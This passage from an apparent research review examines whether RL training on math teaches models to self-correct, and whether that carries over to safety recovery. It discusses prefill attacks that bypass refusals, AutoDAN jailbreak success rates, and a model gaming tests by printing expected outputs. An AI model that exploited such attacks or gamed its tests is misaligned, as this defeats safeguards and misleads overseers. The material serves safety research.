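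To explain the gap, the researchers estimated how often each model got an answer right at the first try and how often it rejected a wrong one. If p is the chance that any one try is right, w is the chance of rejecting a wrong answer, and the model always accepts right ones, then

accuracy = p / (1 − (1 − p) × w)

When p is 20%, a model that never rejects a wrong answer scores 20%, and one that rejects half of them scores 33%. On unfamiliar problems, the model trained by reinforcement learning still rejected 40 to 60% of its wrong answers, while the imitator's rate fell towards zero. This is an improvement in judgment, not just a habit of writing "wait". But the imitator's first tries also got worse faster, so its decisions about which answers to reject don't explain the whole gap between the two models. The task was also long multiplication, where a second try can follow the same simple procedure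 as the first.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) offers a much more ambitious theory. It examines how a small disturbance in the model's activations develops as the model writes. For each step, a matrix describes how a change in the current activations affects the next ones. Multiplying these matrices gives the effect over a whole response, and the size of the product's largest eigenvalue, ρ, indicates whether a disturbance grows or dies away when that effect repeats.

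Their main theorem is that a model has the self-correction blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They add that reinforcement learning pushes ρ below 1, while SFT on error-free examples leaves it above 1. The formal assumptions are mild: each matrix has a bounded effect, each state is the previous one plus an update, the largest eigenvalue is unique, and, for the result about training, each training step is small.

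These assumptions establish a standard fact about when disturbances grow. The link to self-correction depends on a further assumption in the proof, that a model can detect errors that shrink but not errors that grow. The opposite seems at least as plausible, because an error that shrinks leaves less to detect. The proof also assumes that this rule doesn't apply to errors in the user's message, although that difference is what it should explain.

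The theorem about words like "wait" has worse problems. It sets the minimum strength such a word needs at (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), which is zero or negative whenever ρ is at least 1. The threshold is therefore meaningless exactly where the blind spot is supposed to occur, and Petrova and Vejsiu call it vacuous there. In the proof, they derive that the word's effect must be smaller than the threshold, then conclude that it must be larger. They report measurements that fit the theory, but one of the two language models they count as trained by reinforcement learning is a distilled DeepSeek model, so their comparison with SFT is of little use.

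### A new habit or an old one?

GRPO can only reinforce what the model already writes. In the example with eight attempts, if neither successful attempt had contained a recheck, GRPO would have had no rechecking to reinforce. Researchers therefore disagree about whether RLVR creates new abilities or only amplifies old ones.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, present some of the best evidence for amplification. They trained two small base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models did poorly at first and received the same reinforcement learning, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama 30%.

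Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already checked its results and backtracked from dead ends, while Llama mostly didn't. When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviours, it caught up with Qwen during reinforcement learning. Examples with wrong solutions worked as well as examples with right ones, as long as they showed the behaviours, but meaningless filler of the same length didn't help. Reinforcement learning then strengthened checking and backtracking, and weakened two other habits the examples had taught, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target.

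So at least in this case, the model needed to have some of the habit already, and reinforcement learning increased it. The evidence is narrow, though, because Countdown mostly involves trying combinations and rejecting them, which rewards backtracking more than many tasks would.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make a broader argument for amplification based on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. RLVR raises pass@1, but they found that the range of problems a model can solve given enough attempts often narrows as training continues. The base model could already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote. Distillation, by contrast, could introduce new ways of reasoning from the teacher.

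In reply, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the narrowing to overtraining, which could hide new abilities in the overall score. The researchers found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during RLVR. When they updated the model only on the hardest problems, those with no successes in eight attempts, its overall pass@256 rose above the base model's.

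The first of these results is weaker evidence than it seems. If a base model has a one in a thousand chance of solving a problem, it will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. The same model would therefore solve some of the "unsolvable" problems on a second run, and others might need only a small increase in an existing chance. The overall rise in pass@256 is better evidence that the right training can widen the range of problems a model can solve, but it doesn't show whether the model learned anything qualitatively new.

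*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that the two sides may be describing the same thing. In a long chain of reasoning, the chances of getting each step right multiply. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step solution about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. The relative difference grows with longer chains, so a model can go from almost never solving a problem to solving it regularly just by getting better at steps it already knew.

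Most of this dispute is about solving problems, but Bangera and Gupta (2026) studied noticing mistakes directly in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*. They used 13 versions of OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, saved at intervals during RLVR. For each version, they planted arithmetic errors in solutions and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's activations whether an error was present. The probe's score for one kind of error stayed between 0.798 and 0.840, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, with no clear trend. Scores for the other two kinds were just as flat, while the model's accuracy on school word problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

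This suggests that RLVR made the model better at producing answers without giving it a clearer internal signal that something was wrong. But accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, so there wasn't much improvement for a better signal to explain. The first saved version also came after 200 training steps, and a probe only shows that information about an error is present, not that the model uses it. (Their pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, against the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found, but with 128 problems that is a difference of three.)

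Bangera and Gupta also describe work by Venhoff and colleagues, who found that base models already contain the internal directions associated with reasoning and that later training teaches the models when to use those directions. That fits the results on adding "Wait", where one word prompted corrections that the models could already make.

Amplification may be enough to teach self-correction. A model that goes from rechecking its work in one attempt out of fifty to doing so in nearly every attempt has gained the habit, even if RLVR introduced no new behaviour. But amplification makes the outcome depend on the base model, and gives less reason to expect the model to catch errors it previously couldn't recognise.

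### When the habit should not form

The mechanism also predicts that RLVR shouldn't teach self-correction in some cases. If all eight answers to a problem are correct, each gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The same happens if all eight are wrong. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that leaves out both kinds of group for this reason. Even in a group with both correct and wrong answers, training doesn't favor rechecking if the model succeeds just as often without it. As a model's first attempts improve, training may favor rechecking less and less.

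A length penalty can actively discourage rechecking. Some training methods, such as *AALC* (2025), aim for shorter reasoning as well as accurate answers. Suppose all eight attempts are right, but two of them include a recheck and lose 0.2 of their reward for the extra length. The mean is then 0.95 and the standard deviation about 0.087, so the six shorter attempts get +0.58 and the two with rechecks get −1.73. That discourages rechecking as strongly as the earlier example encouraged it, even though every answer was correct. Making the penalty smaller doesn't help in this example, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks in proportion to the penalty. Real training mixes such groups with others in which rechecking corrects an answer, so the result depends on how often each kind occurs.

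If a base model never rechecks its work, RLVR has no rechecking to amplify, as happened with Llama on Countdown. *SRPO* (2025) reports a similar problem in a Qwen model that handles images and text, which rarely revised its first line of reasoning in samples from ordinary GRPO training. The paper's method adds training aimed at reflection. The model's underlying competence at the task also matters. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), models with 3 billion parameters failed to reason about causal questions both before and after RLVR, while larger ones improved.

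The habit can also change form. Late in its Countdown training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing comments such as "too high" about its results and tried one combination after another until one worked. This may be a more efficient way to search for the right answer, but it involves much less explicit judgment of earlier attempts.

Finally, a model may find a way to earn the reward without solving the problem. For example, it could write a program that recognises its tests and prints the expected outputs. GRPO will reinforce this trick as readily as a real solution, so the model can earn the reward without checking its reasoning for mistakes. Learning to cheat may also make a model less safe in other ways. A model can also exploit a reward for reflection by padding its trace with rechecks. *OPERA* (2026) therefore rewards a reflective step only if it makes the reference answer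 more likely, and gives a smaller reward for each further one.

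## Why might the habit carry over from wrong answers to unsafe ones?

A mathematics reward doesn't measure harm, so it can improve safety only by teaching a habit that carries over to other subjects. Ordinary safety training teaches models to refuse at the very start of a response but gives them almost no practice at changing course later. A model that already rechecks its work might be able to notice that it has begun an unsafe response and stop.

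### Safety training acts mostly on the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, called this problem "shallow safety alignment". They gave 330 harmful requests to base models, which had no safety training. Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses 68.6% of the time. When the researchers started each response with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. Gemma-7B's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. So a base model can already continue a refusal, and safety training can make a model do well on ordinary tests by changing little more than the opening of its responses.

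Safety-trained models seem to have taken this shortcut. Qi and colleagues compared them with their base models using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In harmful answers, each pair's predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than at later ones. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never gave harmful responses to direct requests, but it gave them 42.1% of the time when its response was prefilled with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time with the first forty.

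The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Training can bring this product close to zero by making the opening very unlikely, even if the model would always complete the answer once it had begun. In that case, training gives no protection when someone else supplies the opening, because it changed only the probability of the opening.

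Qi and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the responses used in training. People who write example refusals don't start a harmful answer and then stop partway. In RLHF the model writes its own responses, but once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely begins with harmful text, so training can rarely penalize what would have followed.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds another reason. A model learns little from a token it already expected. In SFT, the training signal on the correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so a token with p = 0.05 gets 19 times the signal of one with p = 0.95. Later tokens in a refusal are fairly predictable, so most of the learning happens at the start. The paper's theorem assumes that the probabilities of these later tokens approach 1, but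 they were only around 0.5 in two Llama models, which leaves those tokens with half the maximum signal. Predictability probably explains part of the effect. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes that early tokens also get a stronger training signal because all the later ones depend on them.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) found that models still had this weakness. A 25-token prefill cut refusal rates on one benchmark from nearly 100% to below 10%, even for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens. The test may slightly understate how often reasoning models recover, because it searched only the next 50 tokens for typical refusal phrases and would have missed later refusals.

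Safety training can teach a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, half the time placing between 1 and 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. Harmful continuations after short prefills fell to between 2.8% and 4.5%, but these prefills were all within the range of lengths used in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that a Gemma model with the same kind of training refused between 47% and 61% of the time after 500-token prefills, depending on the benchmark. That is much better than the original model's 0 to 1.3%, but still too low to be dependable.

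Changing the order of the training material may also help. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged curriculum suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did at positions 20 to 100.

### Teaching a model to start again

In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) took a more direct approach by giving models a special reset token. When a model writes this token, the software shows the user only what follows. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it can help the model write something safer.

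The training had two stages. The first, SFT, used examples of unsafe beginnings followed by a reset and a safe response. The second, direct preference optimization (DPO), trained the model on pairs of responses, one better than the other. In some pairs, the better response reset after an unsafe beginning and the worse one continued unsafely. In others, the better response was safe throughout and the worse one interrupted a safe beginning to produce something unsafe.

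After the first stage, SFT, the models rarely reset: Llama-3-8B did so on 0.2% of safety prompts and Gemma-2-2B on 2.4%. After DPO, those rates rose to 49.9% and 60.6%. As in Kumar and colleagues' work on mathematics, examples of correction weren't enough to make the models correct themselves. The full method reduced unsafe responses from 5.3% to 1.5% for Llama and from 10.6% to 6.1% for Gemma. It also cut the success rate of a prefill attack on Llama from 85.0% to 2.6%.

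Without the method, the Llama model was unsafe on about one prompt in twenty. With it, the model reset on about half of the prompts, so most of those resets probably interrupted responses that would have been fine. The models almost never reset on ordinary tasks, so this wouldn't bother most users. The models also failed to reset on some unfamiliar prompts. AutoDAN, an automated method that produces long jailbreaks unlike anything in the training data, succeeded 37% of the time against Llama and 60% against Gemma.

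Later methods made backtracking more precise. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) lets a model go back to any point in its response and replace only the unsafe part. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) trains a similar skill with reinforcement learning.

All of these methods train for safety directly, so they don't show that training on mathematics would have the same effect. But in the 2024 experiments, responses after a reset were almost always safe, which suggests that the models mainly needed something to make them stop. The paper also points out that unsafe text is often easy to recognise once it's written, while errors in reasoning can be harder to spot. If so, a model that has learned to catch subtle mistakes in algebra might find harmful text easier to catch.

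### What mathematics could add, and what it leaves out

RLVR on hard problems avoids the lack of practice that Qi and colleagues describe. A model's own attempts often go wrong, whether early or late, and training reinforces whatever gets them back to the right answer. Mathematics could therefore give a model practice at recovering deep into a response, which safety training rarely provides. Tsui's results give some reason to think the habit is general, since traces from mostly non-mathematical sources improved correction in mathematics. Safety recovery, however, would require the habit to transfer from mathematics to safety.

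For this to work, four things have to happen once a response has started to become unsafe:

1. The model recognises that the content is harmful.
2. It treats the harm as an error.
3. It stops and rechecks.
4. It prefers a safe answer to finishing the task.

Rewards for correct mathematics directly train at most the third.

Models often have the information they need to recognise harm. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, a simple classifier reading a model's activations could tell harmful responses from benign ones with over 99.5% accuracy, even in models that would have carried on writing the harmful response. However, the classifier was this accurate only when it read the activations at an inserted copy of the marker that normally opens the model's turn. It was much less accurate at the last token the model had written. So the model has the information, but it may not be in a form that affects what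 the model writes next.

Inserting the marker and letting the model continue also brought back refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 then refused over 95% of the time, even after prefills of 500 tokens. This closely resembles adding "Wait" to a wrong answer in Tsui's experiments, because in both cases a small insertion brings out a judgment the model could already make. But a newline was far less useful than the marker for detecting harm from the activations, so an interruption alone may not be enough. For the habit to carry over to unsafe answers, a "wait" the model writes itself would have to act more like the marker than the newline.

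**Treating harm as an error.** A mathematics checker never marks anything as harmful, so a model has to learn elsewhere, most likely from safety training, that harm is a reason to change course. Even then, it may recognise harm without refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent the two in different ways, and that a model's decision to refuse may not match its own perception of harm. For example, in *Any-Depth Alignment*, the classifier could read harm almost perfectly from the activations of a small distilled DeepSeek reasoning model, but inserting the marker was less effective at making that model refuse.

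RLVR can help most with getting a model to stop and recheck. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning mainly changes a small number of critical tokens, including "But" and "Wait" at points where the model adjusts its reasoning. If these words also became more likely in the middle of an unsafe response, the model would at least have a chance to reconsider.

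The habit may still not appear when it is needed. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) notes that RLVR doesn't explicitly teach a model when to distrust the text in its context. The paper cites tests by Li and Goyal in which inserting a short corrupted passage into an otherwise correct trace made strong mathematics models fail on problems they had solved. If the habit breaks down this easily in mathematics, it may be unreliable elsewhere too.

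Mathematics rewards could make it harder for a model to put safety ahead of finishing a task. A model that declines to solve an equation earns no reward, so RLVR encourages it to keep going until it has an answer. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in reasoning traces, includes a category for models that recognise they should refuse and then reason their way into complying.

A recheck can also come too late to matter. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that the reasoning trace affects whether a model refuses, which supports the idea that a correction in the trace could help. In distilled models, though, small differences in the trace's first sentence could fully determine the decision. If the first sentence nearly settles the outcome, a recheck later in the trace is unlikely to change it.

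The benefit of training a model to recheck more often depends on the other three requirements. As an invented example, suppose a model meets the first requirement 90% of the time, the second 70%, and the fourth, choosing safety over finishing, 60%, where each rate counts only cases in which it has met the earlier requirements. If it rechecks in 20% of the cases where it should, it recovers about 8% of the time. Raising that 20% to 90% through RLVR would increase recovery to about 34%. But if the model chose safety over finishing only 10% of the time, the same training would raise recovery from about 1% to 6%.

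Some researchers don't rely on the habit carrying over on its own. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) presents a method that trains recovery directly "rather than hoping self-correction will emerge implicitly".

### When more rechecking makes a model safer

More rechecking could also make a model less safe. Cho and colleagues, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, give a theory of RLVR that helps to show when each would happen. They assume that training maximizes

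average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. The KL divergence between them is the sum, over everything the model might write, of π × ln(π / π_ref). It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

Cho and colleagues then divide the model's possible responses to a prompt into "paths", or general routes through a response. Each path r has a success rate g(r) and a safety rate s(r). Their main assumption is that training changes only how often the model takes each path, not these rates. They base this partly on *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025), which found that RLVR mostly makes models choose successful reasoning patterns more often, while each pattern's success rate stays roughly the same.

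Under these assumptions, the best possible result of training multiplies the original probability of each path by

w(r) = exp(g(r) / β)

and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. Successful paths become more common, and a smaller β makes the shift larger. The model's expected safety changes by

Cov(s, w) / E[w]

with both the covariance and the average taken under the original model. The paper presents this as an upper limit on the size of the change, but its proof gives the exact change, including the sign. If successful paths tend to be safer than the rest, training improves safety. If they tend to be less safe, training makes it worse, and if the two are unrelated, nothing changes.

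As an illustration, suppose the original model rechecks its work in 20% of its paths. Rechecked paths always succeed and the others never do. With β = 0.5, rechecked paths have a weight of e² ≈ 7.39 and the others have a weight of 1, so

E[w] = 0.2 × 7.39 + 0.8 × 1 ≈ 2.28

and the share of rechecked paths rises to 0.2 × 7.39 / 2.28 ≈ 65%. The penalty stops it from going further. After subtracting the penalty, the model scores 0.20 if it doesn't change, 0.41 at a share of 65%, and 0.20 again if it rechecks every time.

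What this does to safety depends on how safe the rechecked paths are:

| | Rechecking goes with safety | Rechecking goes with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rechecked paths that are safe | 90% | 30% |
| Other paths that are safe | 30% | 90% |
| Expected safety before training | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Expected safety after training | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Cov(s, w) | +0.61 | −0.61 |
| Change in expected safety | +0.27 | −0.27 |

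With two kinds of path, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (difference in safety) × (difference in weight). The reward is the same in both columns, so the difference in weight is too, and only the difference in safety changes sign.

Either column could describe a real model, because writing "wait" doesn't favour any one result of the recheck. The model might realise that it is helping with something dangerous, decide that its first reluctance was a mistake, or fix a technical error in dangerous instructions.

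The example also makes the large assumption that training on mathematics shifts the paths on a harmful request in the same way as on a mathematics problem. The theory doesn't imply this, because it gives the best behaviour for each prompt separately, and only for prompts that carry the reward. A harmful request has no correct answer to check, so every path has g = 0 and a weight of 1, and the predicted change in safety is zero. Cho and colleagues rely on much the same point when they argue that a well-designed reward preserves safety. Their experiments found little overall change in harmfulness after RLVR, which is consistent with that argument.

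Real models, though, use the same parameters to answer algebra problems and harmful requests rather than learning each prompt separately, so training on one can change the answers to the other. Transfer would have to happen through these shared parameters, which the theory leaves out. The table shows what would follow if the rechecking habit carried over in full, but it is not evidence that the habit does carry over.

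The theory has problems even on prompts that carry the reward. Cho and colleagues appear to have used values of β of 0.001 or less in their own training. At 0.001, a path that succeeds just one percentage point more often than another gets about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times the weight, so the theoretical optimum would put nearly all the weight on the most successful paths. They stopped training early, so it is unlikely to have got that far. They also derive a worst-case limit on how much safety can change, but in the example above that limit is about 1.12, which is uninformative because safety runs from 0 to 1 and cannot change by more than 1.

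Reweighting methods like GRPO can only amplify what the model already does. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports much the same for reinforcement learning in practice. If a model with shallow safety training almost never refuses once it has begun an unsafe response, RLVR will have little to amplify.

To find out which column better describes a real model, researchers would need to measure how often it rechecks on harmful requests before and after RLVR on mathematics, and whether those rechecks make its final answers safer. Simply comparing responses with and without a recheck wouldn't show that rechecking caused any difference in safety, because a model may recheck more on requests it was already inclined to refuse.

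## Is a model safer or less safe after reasoning training?

Most studies send a model the same harmful requests before and after reasoning training and count the unsafe responses. This tests overall safety, which is simpler to measure than recovery. Still, if reasoning training made models much better at recovering and changed nothing else, they should give fewer unsafe responses.

Three papers make this comparison. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* covers six models trained by RLVR and two trained by SFT. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares three reasoning models with the ordinary chat model they are usually said to come from. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tests OLMo 3, a model family with released versions from many stages of training. The percentages below are the share of harmful requests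 that got an unsafe response. The papers used different judges, so only the change within a row means much.

| Training | Starting model | Test | Before | After | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | I-BeaverTails | 26.1% | 28.2% | Cho and colleagues |
| RLVR, mathematics (two models) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | I-BeaverTails | 62.6% | 52.6%, 38.0% | Cho and colleagues |
| RLVR, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | I-BeaverTails | 14.3% | 17.1% | Cho and colleagues |
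| RLVR, code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | I-BeaverTails | 14.3% | 14.9% | Cho and colleagues |
| RLVR, mathematics | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | I-BeaverTails | 9.9% | 15.7% | Cho and colleagues |
| SFT on traces (OpenThinker, s1.1) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | I-BeaverTails | 9.9% | 27.5%, 50.3% | Cho and colleagues |
| SFT on traces (LIMO, s1.1) | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | BeaverTails | 16.7% | 29.5%, 60.4% | Huang and colleagues |
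| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (disputed, see below) | BeaverTails | 16.7% | 50.7% | Huang and colleagues |
| RLVR, mathematics | OLMo 3 7B base | SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 35.1% | Latif and colleagues |
| RLVR, mathematics | OLMo 3 7B base | AILuminate | 35.4% | 39.2% | Latif and colleagues |
| RLVR, code | OLMo 3 7B base | SORRY-Bench | 39.0% | 25.7% | Latif and colleagues |
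| RLVR, code | OLMo 3 7B base | AILuminate | 35.4% | 32.8% | Latif and colleagues |

The rate rose much more in models trained to imitate reasoning traces than in models trained by RLVR, where it sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

### Inside the RLVR average

Cho and colleagues sent each model the same 1,418 harmful requests from five test sets. The largest, I-BeaverTails, has 1,000 requests, and the others cover hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and general harmful questions. A classifier labelled each response as harmful or not, and the team compared each trained model with its starting model.

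Across all RLVR models, the rate of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1). Across the two SFT models, it rose by 24.8 percentage points. The paper concludes that RLVR maintains a model's safety while SFT damages it.

But the small improvement after RLVR comes entirely from the two models built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Weighting the paper's separate results by the number of requests in each test set reproduces both averages, and gives a change of −0.146 for those two models and +0.024 for the other four. On I-BeaverTails, the rate rose for all four of the other models.

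Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialised for mathematics, had a lot of room to improve because it gave harmful responses to 62.6% of the I-BeaverTails requests before RLVR. It's unclear how much it improved. A second automatic judge scored each response from 0 (safest) to 4 (most harmful), and for the model whose harmful-response rate fell from 62.6% to 38.0%, the average score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76. Perhaps the responses became less clear or less complete without becoming refusals, since the first judge was instructed to look for unambiguous cases of harm.

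With 1,000 requests, a difference of one or two points could easily be noise, so the increases in the other four models should also be read cautiously. The code model's increase was only 0.6 points. The largest model had the clearest increase, from 9.9% to 15.7%, but its rates on the other four test sets hardly changed. Overall, RLVR probably had little effect on how these models handled direct harmful requests, though it may have made the ones with safety training slightly worse.

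The comparison with SFT is more reliable. Both SFT models and one of the RLVR models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so these three can be compared directly. Over all five test sets, the harmful-response rate rose by 0.040 after RLVR, and by 0.152 and 0.343 in the two SFT models. The difference is large, but it depends on a single RLVR model, and the amount of training may explain part of it. Cho and colleagues stopped RLVR early and say that it maintained or modestly improved reasoning, and a model that has changed less has had less chance to become unsafe. A better test would compare RLVR and SFT models that had gained equally in reasoning.

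These results don't measure safety recovery. The team sent the harmful requests directly, with no jailbreak or prefill, and judged each response as a whole, so a model that never hesitated would get the same label as one that nearly changed course. All the models handled only text, while *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models* points to degraded safety in models that also handle images.

### Models that learned by imitation

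Huang and colleagues found a much larger loss of safety. They asked each model 1,000 questions from BeaverTails and used a separate moderation model to judge the answers. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the questions, while s1.1-32B did so for 60.4%, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B for 50.7% and LIMO-32B for 29.5%. They attribute this loss to "reasoning training", which they introduce by describing DeepSeek's use of reinforcement learning.

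However, none of these three models went through RLVR. LIMO and s1.1 learned through SFT on small collections of worked solutions, and the DeepSeek model through distillation from R1. *Safety Tax* is therefore good evidence that imitating reasoning traces can make a model less safe, but it provides almost no evidence about RLVR.

The result for s1.1 is the most convincing of the three because Cho and colleagues tested the same model with a different judge and also found a large increase, from 9.9% to 50.3%. The DeepSeek result is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues say that all three models started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives the R1-distilled series as an example of models that did not start from safety-trained ones. If that's right, the distilled model never had the safety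 training it appears to have lost, so the rise from 16.7% to 50.7% isn't a true before-and-after comparison.

Huang and colleagues also observe that the models that reasoned better gave harmful answers more often. On a set of graduate-level science questions, s1.1 scored 58.6%, the DeepSeek model 55.6% and LIMO 49.5%, and their rates of harmful answers follow the same order. With only three models, this could easily be a coincidence. The choice of training examples may matter more, since s1.1 and LIMO each learned from roughly a thousand examples but had very different rates of harmful answers.

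The "tax" in the title is the reasoning accuracy lost when the team fine-tuned s1.1 to restore its safety. They used 1,000 harmful questions, each followed by a short fixed thought and a refusal. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the original chat model's 40.8%. Fine-tuning on examples with longer reasoning before the refusal reduced accuracy less, to 56.3%, but left the rate of harmful answers at 30.8%. A developer who restores safety this way may therefore lose much of the reasoning ability gained in training.

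### One base model, several rewards

OLMo 3 helps show which stages of training reduce safety. Its developers trained one base model with 7 billion parameters along two main branches. Instruct produced an ordinary chat model, and Think produced a reasoning model. Each branch went through SFT, then DPO (training on pairs of better and worse responses), then reinforcement learning. Latif and colleagues tested the models from every stage on SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, two collections of harmful requests, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge.

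| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Think, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| After DPO | 5.3% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 18.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

The final reasoning model was less safe than the final chat model, but the gap already existed after SFT. It then narrowed during reinforcement learning, from 6.9 to 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and from 9.3 to 5.5 on AILuminate. This fits the pattern in the first table, where imitation caused most of the harm. The narrower gap doesn't prove that RLVR made the reasoning model safer, because the two branches had different training data and objectives, and the improvement could have come from parts of the reinforcement learning stage other than mathematics or code.

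The developers also released five "RL-Zero" models, which, like R1-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Each had a different kind of reward, so these models come closer to isolating the effect of mathematics. On SORRY-Bench, the base model was unsafe 39.0% of the time, and the RL-Zero models were unsafe at these rates:

- instruction following, 10.3%
- a mixture, 20.2%
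- code, 25.7%
- mathematics, 35.1%
- general tasks, 55.7%

The kind of reward apparently mattered far more than the use of reinforcement learning. Training on mathematics made little difference here, and on AILuminate the rate moved the other way, rising from 35.4% to 39.2%. Training on code improved both scores, though only slightly on AILuminate. The instruction-following model improved most, which is a little surprising because following instructions would seem to include following harmful ones.

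Some of these differences could come from the prompt format, though. Latif and colleagues gave the base model each request as raw text to continue, while the trained models received it in a chat format. A base model may continue a request without answering it. They also warn that comparisons between the released models do not isolate the effect of reasoning training.

They also tested four small Qwen3 models with thinking switched on and off. Thinking raised the share of unsafe final answers at every size:

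| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

The increase for the 8B model was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.0535). When the researchers also counted unsafe reasoning traces, the increases were larger, between 5.2 and 13.4 points. Part of that is unavoidable, because a model that writes a trace has one more place to write something unsafe.

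Turning thinking on or off leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so this comparison is cleaner than most. But it tests whether thinking makes a trained model less safe, not what the training did. All four models also learned to reason by distillation rather than RLVR, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. The result is evidence against the hope that a model will refuse more often if it thinks first, but it doesn't show that RLVR removes a model's safety.

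### Masked or erased?

A model that becomes less safe after reasoning training may have lost its ability to refuse, or it may still have that ability but not use it. Li and colleagues argue for the second explanation, which would be better for safety recovery because the model could still draw on its ability to refuse.

Their simplest evidence comes from prompting. They tested two distilled DeepSeek models with three existing methods that add safety reminders, examples or other text to the prompt. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, the Llama-based model's rate of harmful responses fell from 33% to between 17% and 27%, and the Qwen-based model's fell from 45% to between 23% and 34%. Since prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, the models must already have been able to refuse some of the requests that they answered without the added text. The models' accuracy on school word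 problems also fell, by between 5 and 13 points.

That trade-off led the team to suspect that reasoning was suppressing refusal. To test this, they looked for the parts of each model that mattered for reasoning but not for safety. They gave each weight (one of the numbers that training adjusts) an importance score:

importance = |weight| × size of the inputs it receives

They calculated these scores once on reasoning problems and once on safety examples. They then removed the weights that were in the top 40% for reasoning but not in the top 30% for safety. This made both models clearly safer. Removing a random 20% of weights had no such effect.

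This is suggestive, but the method makes a safe result fairly likely because it protects the weights that matter for safety, while random removal doesn't. A better control would have protected the same safety weights and removed others at random. The safety examples also came from AdvBench, one of the two test benchmarks, and the team chose the cut-off percentages partly from results on the other, JailbreakBench. A model that refuses more after losing much of its reasoning might simply have become less able to do what users ask.

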